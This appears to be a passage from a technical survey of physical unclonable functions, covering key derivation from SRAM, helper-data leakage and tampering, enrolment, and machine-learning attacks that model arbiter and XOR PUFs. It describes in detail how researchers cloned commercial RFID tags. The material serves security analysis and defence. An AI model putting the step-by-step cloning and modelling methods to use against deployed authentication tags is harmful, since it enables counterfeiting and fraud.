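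To make later corrections easier, the enroller can read the response several times and store the most common value of each bit. This takes a little longer at the factory but adds nothing to the chip. The chip can also take a majority vote each time it needs the key, but Delvaux and colleagues point out that this helps only with cells that rarely flip. A cell that starts as 1 half of the time stays unpredictable no matter how many times the chip reads it.

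### How much correction a key needs

Suppose 10% of cells give the wrong value and the chip uses 11 cells for each bit of the key. The decoder gets a bit wrong only if at least six of its 11 cells are wrong. The chance of this is

C(11,6) × 0.1^6 × 0.9^5 + C(11,7) × 0.1^7 × 0.9^4 + … ≈ 0.0296%

A 128-bit key works only if every bit is correct. If each bit has a 0.000296 probability of being wrong, the key fails with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.000296)^128, or about 3.7%. A machine that needs the key to start would fail about one time in 27, which is too often to be practical. Designers usually aim for less than one failure in a million.

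A designer could reach that target by using 31 cells per bit. A more efficient design keeps the 11-cell groups and adds an outer code to correct the few errors they leave. The Golay code, for instance, stores 12 bits in 24 and corrects up to three errors. Eleven such blocks hold 132 bits and take 2,904 cells. A block fails if four or more of its 24 bits are still wrong, which happens about 8 times in 100 billion, so the whole key fails about once in a billion attempts. The 31-cell design takes 3,968 cells and fails roughly a thousand times as often.

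Schrijen and van der Leest designed a version for the noisiest memory they had measured. They assumed that 21% of cells would be wrong, which an 11-cell repetition code reduces to about 1.5% of bits. The outer code is a BCH code, a widely used type that can correct many errors in a long block. It uses three blocks of 255 bits and can correct 21 errors in each, although only about four are expected. The design uses 1.03 kilobytes of SRAM and, by their calculation, fails less than once in a billion attempts. It recovers 345 bits, which the hash function compresses to a 128-bit key.

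These calculations treat all cells as equally noisy. Delvaux and colleagues show that when some cells are noisier than others, the formula still gives the right average over many chips, but not the variation between them. A maker could therefore meet its target failure rate on average and still ship some chips that fail far more often.

### What the helper data gives away

For the 11-cell code, the helper data consists of 10 published bits, which show whether each of the other ten cells agrees with the first. If every cell is perfectly random, one bit stays secret, as the designer intended. If each cell has only 0.9 bits of min-entropy, the group has 9.9 bits in total. The standard bound subtracts the 10 published bits from that total, so it guarantees no secrecy.

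The actual loss depends on how far the cells are from random. In the five-bit example, an outsider must choose between 01101 and 10010. If cells start as 1 in 60% of cases, the candidate with three ones is 1.5 times as likely as the one with two, so the best guess is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. In larger groups, the two candidates can differ more in their number of ones, which makes guessing easier.

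Delvaux and colleagues derived an exact formula for the min-entropy left in a group of n independent cells with the same bias. If a share b of cells has the less common value, the min-entropy left is −log2 of the probability that at most (n−1)/2 cells in the group have that value. The table applies the formula to groups of 11.

| Cells with the more common value | Min-entropy per cell | Left after publishing, by the standard bound | Left after publishing, by the exact formula |
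|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51.8% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 53.6% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.41 |

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the bound. Yu, Devadas and colleagues, in *Security and Reliability Properties of Syndrome Coding Techniques*, warn that if 51.52% of a PUF's bits are ones, a 33-cell repetition code leaks every secret bit. *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes* (2014) calls this problem the repetition code pitfall. Delvaux and colleagues consider the 2014 paper's conclusions exaggerated, because the bound gives only the largest possible loss. Their formula leaves about 0.8 bits per group in the 33-cell example, which supports their view. But the formula covers only bias, and the loss can be larger if neighbouring cells also tend to have the same value. Delvaux and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

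Even on the more favourable calculation, the key needs more cells than its length suggests. At 0.9 bits per cell, the 24 groups in a Golay block hold 24 × 0.75, or about 18 bits of min-entropy. The Golay code requires publishing another 12 bits, so a block is guaranteed to contribute only about 6 secret bits. A 128-bit key then needs 22 blocks and 5,808 cells, twice as many as before. With a 60/40 bias, the 24 groups hold less than 10 bits of min-entropy, and the 12 published bits could reveal all of it, so adding more blocks does not help.

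In *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, Maes, van der Leest and colleagues found a similar limit for a published generator with eight-cell groups and a Golay code. It was secure only if between 41.8% and 58.2% of the cells started as 1. The bit positions on the 708 sensor nodes, where about 40% or 60% of nodes gave a 1, fall just outside this range. The 1.03-kilobyte design of Schrijen and van der Leest uses 8,415 cells and publishes 8,070 bits about them, so the standard bound guarantees a 128-bit key only if each cell has at least 0.974 bits of min-entropy. They had allowed for imperfect cells differently, by using a compression program to estimate how much information two readings of a memory share.

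### Removing the bias, or avoiding the code

One remedy is to remove the bias from the bits before applying the code. John von Neumann's method takes the cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 or 10. If both cells have the same bias, 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the remaining bits are unbiased. The helper data must also list the pairs that were kept. Maes and colleagues prove that this list, together with the code's helper data, leaks nothing about the key, whatever the level of bias.

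If 30% of cells start as 1, the method needs 5,334 cells to produce 1,000 fair bits. Maes and colleagues cut this to 2,794 by keeping both bits of each pair and choosing a repetition code with an even number of cells. Each bit of a pair completely determines the other, but the repetition code would cause the same loss anyway. Going through the discarded pairs again, in groups of four, reduces the number further, to about 1.5 cells per bit.

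The proof requires both cells in a pair to have the same bias, which is not guaranteed. On the sensor nodes, a pair could combine a position where 60% of nodes gave a 1 with a position where 40% did. The pair would then read 10 in 36% of nodes and 01 in 16%, so the debiased bit would be a 1 in 69% of the kept pairs, which is further from even than either original position. A designer with such a memory has to pair positions from the same group.

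*A trivial debiasing scheme for Helper Data Systems* (Škorić, 2018) describes a simpler method that gives up some of the randomness to remove much more of the noise. It reports that this method outperforms the one-pass and two-pass versions of von Neumann's method.

Index-based coding is another approach, which needs no repetition code. The enroller measures how strongly each PUF output in a group of, for example, 16 favours a 1 or a 0. To store a secret 1, it publishes the position of the output that most strongly favours 1, and to store a 0, the position of the one that most strongly favours 0. An outsider learns which output is extreme but not in which direction. If the outputs are independent and equally distributed, the published positions reveal nothing about the secret, even when the PUF is heavily biased. Independence is difficult to verify in practice, as Yu, Devadas and colleagues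 acknowledge in their comparison.

*Performance Metrics and Empirical Results of a PUF Cryptographic Key Generation ASIC*, by Yu, Sowell and colleagues, describes a chip that implements this scheme with ring oscillators and a BCH code that corrects six errors in 63 bits. They enrolled the circuits at 25 °C and tested them between −65 and 125 °C and at up to 20% above or below the normal voltage. All 1.75 million blocks were correct, and the outer code never had to correct more than three errors. They report a failure rate below 0.58 per million blocks. A 128-bit key takes five blocks, so the test supports a claim of fewer than about 9 failures per million keys at 95% confidence. The 133 circuits were on only 19 chips.

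A maker might instead pick the most stable cells and discard the rest. Delvaux and colleagues show that this selection strengthens any bias. If 60% of cells start as 1 and the maker keeps the most strongly biased third, about 68% of the selected cells will start as 1. The maker can also publish how reliable each cell is, so that the decoder can give more weight to the steady ones. This lets the chip use fewer cells, but an outsider can use the same information to make better guesses. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) proposes other families of error-correcting codes, including Reed–Muller and Reed–Solomon codes, that are shorter or easier to decode.

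In *Improving the Reliability of FPGA CRO PUFs*, Cook, Tripp and colleagues try to make error correction unnecessary. Their configurable ring oscillators have about a trillion settings, compared with eight in Maiti and Schaumont's design, and a search of 256 trials finds the best one for each pair. In tests on only six FPGA boards, no bits changed within the rated voltage range, and they put the bit error rate below one in a million. The usual target is a failure rate of one in a million for whole keys. At one error per million bits, a 128-bit key would fail about once in 7,800 attempts.

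### Changing the helper data and watching for failures

Helper data is public, and an attacker may also be able to change it. Yu, Devadas and colleagues note that designers generally assume it has some protection against changes. Delvaux and colleagues assume it has none, since an attacker who holds the device can rewrite an ordinary memory chip.

The simplest attack works on a design that publishes a list of selected cells and does no further correction. The attacker replaces one cell on the list with its neighbour and restarts the device. If the device still works, the two cells have the same value, and if it fails, their values differ. By repeating this along the memory, the attacker learns which cells match. This leaves only two candidates for the full response, which differ in every bit.

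Error correction hides a single changed bit, but an attacker can still learn each cell's error rate by altering the helper data. In the code-offset construction, flipping a bit of helper data has the same effect as an error in the corresponding cell, so the attacker can add errors and measure how much more often the device fails. Flipping the bit for an unreliable cell changes the failure rate differently from flipping the bit for a steady one, and the attacker can detect this difference by repeating the test many times.

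Splitting the response into blocks creates another weakness if an attacker can test each block separately. Eleven blocks of 12 secret bits have 2^132 combinations, far too many to try, but testing one block at a time leaves only 11 × 4,096, or about 45,000, candidates. Delvaux and colleagues describe how to do this for some unusual codes, but found that the ordinary linear codes in published designs resist the attack. Designs that publish the reliability of each cell are more vulnerable, because the attacker can mark chosen cells as worthless, so that the decoder ignores them, and narrow down the secret from the pattern of failures.

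The attacker can do all of this without seeing the key, by observing whether the device starts. For example, the device may need the right key to decrypt its own software. A device that encrypts any number sent to it reveals more, because the attacker can also tell when two versions of the helper data lead to different keys.

Storing a hash of the key and comparing it after each reconstruction does not stop these attacks, because the attacker can still count the failed comparisons. A better defence is to hash the key and the helper data together. Any change to the helper data then causes a mismatch, whether or not the chip recovered the right key, so a failure gives the attacker no information. The attacker cannot compute a new matching hash without knowing the key. *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Authenticated Key Agreement from Close Secrets* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2010) formally treats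 extractors that must work even when an all-powerful adversary controls the channel.

With the joint hash, the chip still runs its decoder on false helper data before it detects the change, and an attacker can measure its power consumption during that time. A digital signature on the helper data prevents this if the chip verifies the signature before decoding. The chip then needs a public key that nobody can replace, which requires a small amount of the protected memory that the PUF was meant to avoid.

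Attackers may not need to change anything if the key comes from a strong PUF. Strieder, Frisch and Pehl showed that they can attack such designs with only the public helper data and challenges, even though the responses stay secret. This is another reason to derive keys from SRAM or another weak PUF.

### Binding the key to a part

A buyer can use a reconstructed key to identify a particular part only if a trusted record links the key to that part. The maker can store a copy of the key on a server and check the part as it would any chip with a stored key. Alternatively, the chip can use the key as a seed to calculate a private key and a matching public key. The maker reads out the public key and signs a *certificate*, a statement that links this key to a serial number, a grade and a date. To check the part, the buyer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key,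 and the buyer verifies this signature and the maker's signature on the certificate.

| | Response table | Copy of the key on a server | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits the part needs | Strong PUF | PUF, error correction and encryption | PUF, error correction and digital signatures |
| Secrets the verifier holds | Unused pairs for each part | One key for each part | None |
| What a thief of those secrets can do | Answer the stored challenges | Imitate every part | Nothing, as there are none |
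| Checks without a connection | Only with a copy of the secrets | Only with a copy of the secrets | Yes, except for revocation |
| After a loss of all records | Measure every part again | Enrol every part again | Continue, if each part carries its certificate |

Certificates are the best choice for parts that many strangers will want to check. The response table suits parts too cheap to include encryption and owners who check only their own stock. Delvaux and colleagues describe a compromise, the reverse fuzzy extractor, in which the chip produces new helper data at each check and a server does the computationally intensive error correction. This simplifies the chip, but each check may reveal a little more about its response.

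### Who measures first

Kietzmann and colleagues describe enrolment as a trusted process, and every later check depends on its being done correctly. A certificate shows only that somebody presented a public key to the maker's signing system. A dishonest operator at the enrolment station could generate a key pair on a laptop, obtain a certificate for it and load the private key into any number of chips. Those chips would pass every check even though no PUF had produced their key.

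A maker can limit this risk by running the enrolment station itself and letting the signing system accept keys only from that station. The maker should also compare the number of certificates with the number of good dies found in wafer testing, since a surplus would suggest extra chips or invented keys. After enrolment, the chip should permanently block the commands that read its raw response or create new helper data. Delvaux and colleagues recommend this one-time interface because enrolling a chip repeatedly can leak more information than enrolling it once.

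A buyer who does not trust the factory can measure the part's fingerprint on arrival and compare later readings with it. A match shows that the part is the one that arrived, but not that it is genuine, because a counterfeit also has a stable fingerprint. The comparison is still useful to a buyer who has examined a shipment in a laboratory and wants to detect any later substitution.

When a part is sold, the seller can keep a copy of its response table and use it to imitate the part. The buyer therefore has to record responses to new challenges and discard the old table. A shared key needs replacing for the same reason. With a certificate, the part keeps its identity and the seller has no secret to pass on. However, the certificate does not show who owns the part, so the owners need a separate, signed record of the sale.

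**Revocation.** A maker that learns a part has been stolen or compromised can put the part's certificate on a public list, but a buyer who checks offline with an old copy of the list will still accept the part. If the design derives the key from the codeword instead of the response, the maker can replace the key without replacing the chip by choosing a new random codeword. However, two sets of helper data for one chip may reveal more than one set does. According to Maes and colleagues, the classic code-offset construction is safe in this respect, but the efficient forms of von Neumann debiasing are not. They offer another variant that marks discarded pairs as missing instead of removing them, which is safe to repeat but needs a stronger code. If the response itself has leaked, the owner has to retire the part, because anyone who knows the response can combine it with any public helper data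 to calculate the key, even after the codeword changes.

If a maker loses its response table and has no backup, it cannot safely enrol its parts again by measuring them. The old table was the only evidence of which parts were genuine, and a new measurement would enrol a counterfeit just as readily. If each part carries its own certificate, the certificates remain usable after such a loss, but security then depends on keeping the maker's signing key secret. Anyone who steals the key can certify any chip, and the maker must then replace the certificates of all parts whose enrolment it can still prove by other means.

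### Products and the ISO standard

Commercial chips use SRAM PUFs mainly to protect keys. NXP's LPC55S69 microcontroller has a PUF controller with its own SRAM. At enrolment the controller outputs an "activation code", NXP's name for the helper data, which the device maker stores in flash memory. The PUF's key then encrypts the application's keys, and the encrypted copies can also be stored in flash. The controller can send a decrypted key directly to the chip's encryption engine, so that software never handles it. A device maker that enrols its own microcontrollers can later recognise them, but the enrolment does not prove that NXP made them.

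Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs also use an SRAM PUF to protect keys and data in their built-in memory. Microchip signs a certificate for each device, which a buyer can verify to detect a fake or remarked part. The PUF protects secrets in both products, but the certificate provides the evidence of origin.

Chips without a PUF controller can do some of this in software. Kietzmann and colleagues added SRAM fingerprints to RIOT, an open-source operating system that runs on about 250 kinds of small device. On the hardware they tested, the software derives a key with more than 128 bits of security. It first has to make sure the power was off, because a restart without a power cut leaves old data in the SRAM.

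The international standard for PUFs, ISO/IEC 20897, has two parts. Part 1, from 2020, sets out security requirements for a PUF's responses and its resistance to tampering and copying. The requirements a product must meet depend on its use, so the standard also describes typical applications. Part 2, from 2022, covers testing, which combines a review of the design with statistical analysis of responses from one PUF or a batch. A buyer who sees the standard on a data sheet should ask which requirements the maker tested, on how many chips, and at what temperatures and voltages.

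## Testing whether software can predict the responses

A verifier's response table protects a strong PUF only if nobody else can predict the responses. In the 256-bit example of the previous section, a genuine part got about 15 bits wrong on average, and a false part got about 128 wrong. A program that predicts 95% of the responses would get about 13 wrong, so any error limit high enough to accept the genuine part would also accept the program.

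To build such a program, an attacker needs recorded challenge-response pairs. According to Rührmair and colleagues, the attacker can eavesdrop on authentication checks, because simple protocols send the pairs unencrypted, or borrow the chip and send it challenges directly. Most electronic strong PUFs run at a few megahertz, so an attacker who borrows the chip briefly can record a large number of pairs.

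### A race as a weighted sum

An arbiter PUF outputs 1 if the upper signal arrives first. At each stage, a challenge bit of 0 adds a small amount *a* to the upper signal's lead. A bit of 1 swaps the tracks, which reverses the sign of the lead, and the stage then adds a different amount, *b*. Random manufacturing differences determine *a* and *b* for each stage. The table gives made-up values for three stages, in picoseconds.

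| Stage | Added if the bit is 0 (a) | Added if the bit is 1 (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 |

For the challenge 011, the upper signal's lead after the first stage is 5 picoseconds. The second stage reverses the lead to −5 and adds 4, which gives −1. The third stage reverses that to 1 and subtracts 2, which gives −1 again. The upper signal therefore finishes 1 picosecond behind, and the response is 0.

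A single formula can cover all challenges. Let s be 1 for a challenge bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1, and let m = (a + b)/2 and h = (a − b)/2. Each stage then multiplies the lead by s and adds m + sh. Starting from a lead of zero, the three stages give:

- after stage 1: s₁h₁ + m₁
- after stage 2: s₁s₂h₁ + s₂(m₁ + h₂) + m₂
- after stage 3: s₁s₂s₃h₁ + s₂s₃(m₁ + h₂) + s₃(m₂ + h₃) + m₃

The last line is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the chip. Its *features*, x₁ = s₁s₂s₃, x₂ = s₂s₃ and x₃ = s₃, depend only on the challenge, so anyone can calculate them. With the values above, the lead is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 2.

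| Challenge | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Lead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 001 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 010 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 111 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

The three features of a challenge are the coordinates of one corner of a cube. The plane where lead = 0 cuts the cube, with all the 1 responses on one side and all the 0 responses on the other. Each recorded pair shows which side of the plane one corner is on, which rules out some possible planes. With 64 stages there are 2^64 corners, but the plane has only 65 weights.

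The attacker can find these weights by *logistic regression*. This method starts with arbitrary weights and uses them to give each recorded challenge a probability:

P(response = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄))

With the example weights, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99% and a lead of −1 gives 27%. The program adjusts the weights in small steps until the recorded responses, taken together, are as probable as possible. It does not require the delays in picoseconds, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any response.

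### How few pairs it takes

From simulations, Rührmair and colleagues derived a rule for the number of pairs that an attacker needs to predict a k-stage arbiter with error rate e:

N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1) / e

For 64 stages, 640 challenge-response pairs gave 95% accuracy and 2,555 gave 99%, and the calculation took a fraction of a second. For 128 stages, the same accuracies required 1,350 and 5,570 pairs. Doubling the number of stages squares the number of possible challenges but only about doubles the number of pairs an attacker needs. If each check uses a 256-bit response, an eavesdropper has 768 pairs after three checks.

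Responses from real chips are about as easy to predict as simulated ones. On arbiters made in a 65 nm process, attackers reached 90% accuracy with 500 challenge-response pairs. Rührmair and colleagues recorded 200,000 pairs from each of ten arbiters on FPGAs and ten on custom 45 nm chips, applying each challenge five times and keeping the majority response. In both groups, 650 pairs gave more than 95% accuracy and 6,500 gave more than 99%.

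When the supply voltage varied by 5%, the FPGA arbiters repeated only 95.1% of their responses and the custom chips 96.8%. The program therefore predicted a chip's responses more accurately than the chip could reproduce them, which is the standard Rührmair and colleagues propose for a successful attack. Getting the error far below 1% took many more challenge-response pairs, because real circuits deviate slightly from the weighted sum. An attacker has little need for that accuracy, since a verifier has to tolerate more errors than that anyway.

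### Combining several arbiters

The obvious countermeasure was to hide the result of each race. An XOR arbiter PUF sends a challenge to several arbiters and outputs only the XOR of their responses, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A single plane in the original features no longer separates the 0s from the 1s. For four 64-stage arbiters, separating them with a plane would require a weight for each of about 680,000 products of features.

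Logistic regression can avoid this by fitting the 260 weights of the four arbiters directly, but it may settle on a poor solution and have to start again. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) lists how many pairs this method needed in Becker's earlier work with Tobisch. The last column of the table is for a different attack, which Becker introduced in 2015 and tested on simulated arbiters.

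| Arbiters combined | Regression, 64 stages | Regression, 128 stages | Attack on unreliable responses, 128 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 | 65,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 90,000 | 975,000 | |
| 6 | 750,000 | 22 million | |
| 7 | 5 million | 400 million | |
| 8 | 50 million | | 300,000 |
| 9 | 350 million | | |
| 16 | | | 500,000 |
| 32 | | | 2 million |

With regression, each additional 64-stage arbiter multiplied the number of challenge-response pairs used by about 7 to 10. Rührmair and colleagues found that the minimum needed to determine the weights grows only in proportion to the number of arbiters. If that holds for nine arbiters, about 30,000 pairs should be enough for 99% accuracy. The other 350 million make the search more likely to find the right weights. The protection from extra arbiters therefore comes from the difficulty of the search, and a better search method can remove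 it without any new access to the chip.

A designer also can't keep adding arbiters, because an error in any one of them flips the output. In Becker's simulations, a single arbiter repeated 98% of its responses, eight combined repeated 86%, and 32 repeated only 64%. Rührmair and colleagues suggested lengthening the arbiters instead, because this does not make them less stable. In 2013 they reported that their attacks could not break eight arbiters of 512 stages. Within about a year, attackers had broken that size too, with the help of power and timing measurements.

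### Learning from the unreliable answers

Becker's attack uses the noise in the responses. If an arbiter gives different answers to the same challenge, one signal's lead over the other must be close to zero. An attacker who repeats each challenge several times therefore learns which leads are small, even without using the values of the answers.

In an XOR design, the output is unstable whenever any one of the arbiters has a close race. The attacker can therefore look for one arbiter at a time:

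1. Generate many random sets of weights for a single arbiter.
2. For each set, calculate which of the recorded challenges would produce a close race.
3. Compare this list with the challenges whose output was actually unstable, and keep the sets that match best.
4. Make slightly altered copies of these sets and repeat.

Close races in the other arbiters spoil some of the matches, but they only add noise to the search. Different runs find different arbiters, and once the attacker has found them all, the program can XOR their predicted responses. Each search fits 129 weights for a 128-stage design, however many arbiters the designer combines.

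Becker says that the data the attack needs grows linearly with the number of arbiters. Going from 16 to 32 arbiters in fact quadrupled it, but regression would have needed far more challenge-response pairs than anyone could collect. The attack on 32 arbiters took 60 hours on 16 processor cores. Its model predicted responses correctly 83.6% of the time, while the simulated circuit repeated its own responses 63.7% of the time.

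Designers could counter this by making the responses more stable. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues prove that any number of arbiters can form a stable XOR design if each arbiter repeats its race and takes a majority vote, and they know of no attack that could model it in a practical (polynomial) time. However, a hundred votes multiply the circuit's work by a hundred and cut the effective noise only about tenfold. In Becker's simulations of eight arbiters, a tenfold cut in noise raised the data an attacker needed about eightfold, from 300,000 pairs to 2.5 million. For lasting protection, each arbiter would have to take so many votes that unstable challenges become too rare to find.

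### A commercial tag copied in 172 milliseconds

Becker also attacked commercial tags from an RFID company that bought its PUF chips from another manufacturer. The tags were sold as stickers, smartcards and wristbands. The stickers cost a few cents each in bulk and were meant for medicines and luxury goods, while the smartcards and wristbands were apparently for payment and access control.

Each tag contains one 64-stage arbiter. The reader sends a 64-bit challenge, which the tag expands into a series of further challenges. The tag shuffles each of these in four ways, runs the arbiter on all four versions and XORs the four answers to produce one output bit. A full response has 256 of these bits.

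The company wanted shops and customers to check tags without an internet connection, so during production the manufacturer determined each arbiter's weights and stored them encrypted on the tag. A reader with the secret key decrypts the weights, calculates the expected response and accepts the tag if the real response is close enough. This works only because software can predict the PUF's responses, which also allows anyone who extracts the key from a single reader to imitate every tag whose weights that key decrypts.

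The company had supplied a program for testing tags that calculated the expected responses, so Becker could work out the tag's complete design from it without stealing the key or opening a chip. A laptop then sent challenges to a tag through an ordinary reader. Each 256-bit response took 43 milliseconds, so four responses, or 1,024 challenge-response pairs, took 172 milliseconds. Logistic regression needed about 40 seconds to find the model's weights. The model was right 85.8% of the time, and the tags themselves repeated 87.5% of their bits. The attack worked on all ten tags that Becker tried.

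To make a copy, Becker loaded the weights into a Chameleon, a programmable card that costs less than $25 and, unlike most commercial tags, lets its owner set the identification number. Becker rounded the weights to 5-bit numbers so that the card's small processor could respond before the reader timed out. About 20% of the copy's response bits differed from the expected ones, roughly the same as for genuine tags, and the company's test program accepted the copy as authentic. With 16-bit weights, Becker's model was more accurate than the one the manufacturer had stored on the tag.

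A thief would have to hold a reader or a suitable phone within about 5 centimetres of the tag for a fifth of a second. Becker could read a smartcard tag inside a wallet in the back pocket of a pair of jeans.

Limiting the number of checks would hardly have protected the tags, because four responses are so little data. A larger XOR design would not have protected them either. Becker combined the recorded outputs of eight tags, so each final bit depended on 32 races, and the attack on unreliable responses still found the weights from 400,000 pairs in 13 minutes. At the reader's speed, an attacker could collect that many single responses in little more than a minute, or repeat each challenge five times in under six minutes.

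### Putting ring oscillators in order

Designers normally keep the output of ring oscillators inside the chip, but some have proposed using them as a strong PUF, in which the challenge selects two rings and the response shows which is faster. With 256 rings, only 32,640 comparisons are possible, so an attacker could record them all.

An attacker who can choose the challenges can use the chip as the comparison step of a standard sorting program. Merge sort, for instance, puts 256 items in order with at most 1,793 comparisons. The attacker can work out every response from that order, without learning the frequencies.

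Someone who can only eavesdrop on randomly chosen challenges needs more of them. Rührmair and colleagues calculated that an eavesdropper needs 14,060 pairs to learn enough about the order of 256 rings to predict 99% of responses. For 1,024 rings, the eavesdropper needs 83,941 pairs, about a sixth of all possible pairs. The owner of such a device can also use these numbers as a rough upper limit on how many responses it can reveal before it needs replacing.

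### Hiding a bit inside the challenge

In another family of designs, feed-forward arbiters, the result of the race through the first stages sets a switch further along the track. This creates sudden jumps that logistic regression handles badly, but a search by mutation and selection, like the one Becker later used, can cope with them. Rührmair and colleagues used 50,000 challenge-response pairs to model simulated circuits with eight feed-forward loops and 128-bit challenges. The best of 40 runs reached 99% accuracy.

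The interpose PUF, presented in 2019, was a more careful attempt, because its designers tested it against the attacks known at the time, including Becker's. It has two layers, each an XOR arbiter PUF. The upper layer turns the challenge into one bit, which the circuit inserts into the middle of the same challenge. The lower layer receives this longer challenge and produces the output. An attacker never sees the inserted bit. A random guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong bit changes the output for about half of the challenges, so a model built on such guesses cannot exceed 75% accuracy.

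Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, got past this limit by modelling the layers in turn. They found that logistic regression can recover much of the lower layer even when one bit of each challenge is hidden and has to be guessed. The attacker then runs this rough model twice for every recorded challenge, once with the hidden bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If the two predictions differ, the recorded output shows which value the hidden bit had. These values are the upper layer's responses, so the attacker can use them to model that layer. The attacker then uses the upper model to guess the hidden bits more accurately and retrains the lower model with them.

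The designers had claimed that an interpose PUF with eight arbiters in each layer was about as hard to model as an XOR of 12. Splitting the layers made it about as hard as an XOR of eight. Wisiol and colleagues broke simulated versions of this size with 300 million challenge-response pairs, and versions with one arbiter above and nine below with 750 million. A chip that answers a million challenges a second would supply the larger number in 12.5 minutes. The hardest cases took between one and eight weeks on an eight-core computer, so a larger interpose PUF might still be impractical to model this way. Researchers have since adapted the attack on unreliable responses to the interpose PUF.

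Neural networks build their own internal model of the circuit, which has made it easier to attack many designs with similar tools. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of published attacks by the number of challenge-response pairs needed to exceed 90% accuracy. A plain 64-stage arbiter took 2,000 pairs, an XOR of six arbiters took 800,000 or 2 million, and an XOR of seven took 2.4 million or 20 million. Feed-forward designs with one to three loops took between 20,000 and 120,000. The numbers for XOR designs are of the same order as those for regression.

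### Can anyone prove that a design is safe?

Fei and colleagues note that designers usually test a new PUF against existing attacks, which may not suit it. A feed-forward XOR design from 2020, for example, was not broken until 2024. They propose a test that does not depend on any learning program. It simulates a million PUFs of one design with random delays and groups those that give the same responses to a few known challenges. If the members of a group also tend to agree on new challenges, the known responses can help predict the new ones.

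In a worked example with three weights, three known responses let an attacker predict a fourth correctly just over 70% of the time. For a 64-stage arbiter, one known challenge-response pair measurably shifted the odds on other challenges, though the shift was smaller for a feed-forward design. The test also found a shift for the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge. Nobody has reported breaking this design, but Fei and colleagues conclude that it is not secure.

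That conclusion goes too far, because any PUF with a limited number of internal delays reveals something about them with each response, and the XOR figures show that an attacker may still need an enormous amount of computing to use that information. The method also runs out of simulated PUFs quickly. If each known response splits the groups roughly in half, about 20 responses leave nearly all of a million PUFs in groups of one, whereas real attacks use thousands or millions of responses. The test can help reject a bad design before anyone builds it, but passing it would not show that a design can withstand an attacker who has recorded many responses.

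A complete proof is probably unattainable for now, for a reason Wisiol and colleagues sketch in a footnote. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of delays reproduces a set of recorded pairs. Proving that no fast program can find such delays would therefore appear to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Cipher designers face the same difficulty and rely on years of failed attacks by capable people.

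### A resistor-capacitor design that five models could not learn

Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, claim that their circuit of resistors and capacitors strongly resists machine-learning attacks. A 32-bit challenge selects a path through the network, and the chip measures the delay and turns it into a 32-bit response. They collected 80,000 challenge-response pairs for each of several configurations of their prototype and used 70% for training.

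Acharya and colleagues tried five general-purpose models: a decision tree, a random forest (many trees that vote), the boosted-tree program XGBoost, a neural network, and a series of networks that correct one another. All five reproduced the training data perfectly. On new challenges, they predicted between 50.1% and 53.3% of bits correctly and never got a whole response right. The researchers conclude that nobody can learn the relation between challenge and response.

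The results are poor evidence for this. On average, 55% of the response bits were ones, so a program that always outputs 1 would be right about 55% of the time, more often than any of the five models. The models did not learn even this simple pattern, probably because Acharya and colleagues deliberately trained them until they had memorised the training data. A model that has only memorised its training data makes more or less random predictions on new data.

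The models also received the raw challenge bits. In an arbiter PUF, the useful features are products of up to 64 such bits, and a program that must discover these products itself is at a great disadvantage to one that starts with the right formula. Acharya and colleagues didn't derive a formula for their own circuit, although the behaviour of resistors and capacitors is well understood. They also didn't try logistic regression or repeat challenges to look for unstable bits. Their comparison with weaker designs uses accuracies from earlier papers, so it doesn't show that their five models, trained in this way, could have broken a PUF known to be weak.

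The 80,000 pairs are also a small dataset. Fei and colleagues note that accuracy tends to stay near 50 or 60% until an attack succeeds, and then jumps above 90%. Regression needed 750,000 pairs to break an XOR of six arbiters, so the XOR design might also have looked unlearnable at 80,000.

To identify a chip, responses must be repeatable as well as unpredictable. A circuit that outputs pure noise would defeat every model but could not identify anything. The 2026 paper leaves repeatability to an earlier publication but describes the circuit's behaviour as "non-deterministic", which would be a serious fault in a fingerprint. A fair test would report both how often the circuit repeats a bit and how often the model predicts it, for the same chips and conditions.

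A 32-bit challenge has only about 4.3 billion values. At a thousand readings a second, an attacker could record every response in 50 days and store them in 17 gigabytes, without using machine learning. Karimian points out that even a very large number of challenges does not make a PUF unpredictable.

### Designs that these attacks do not reach

Modelling attacks need recorded responses, so they don't affect a weak PUF, such as SRAM, whose response never leaves the chip. Each SRAM cell also has its own random mismatch, so learning the values of some cells reveals little about the rest. Rührmair and colleagues mention strong PUFs built on a similar principle from large arrays of independent elements. An attacker can't use known responses from such an array to predict the others, but the array takes up a lot of space and has to be slow to read so that an attacker can't copy it all.

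A strong PUF can also pass its responses through a hash function before they leave the chip. The attacker then sees only the hash, which changes completely if one response bit changes. A model that predicts 90% of the bits correctly looks no better than one that predicts 50%, so the program can't improve its weights step by step. According to Rührmair and colleagues, this stops modelling attacks unless the attacker can probe the signals inside the chip.

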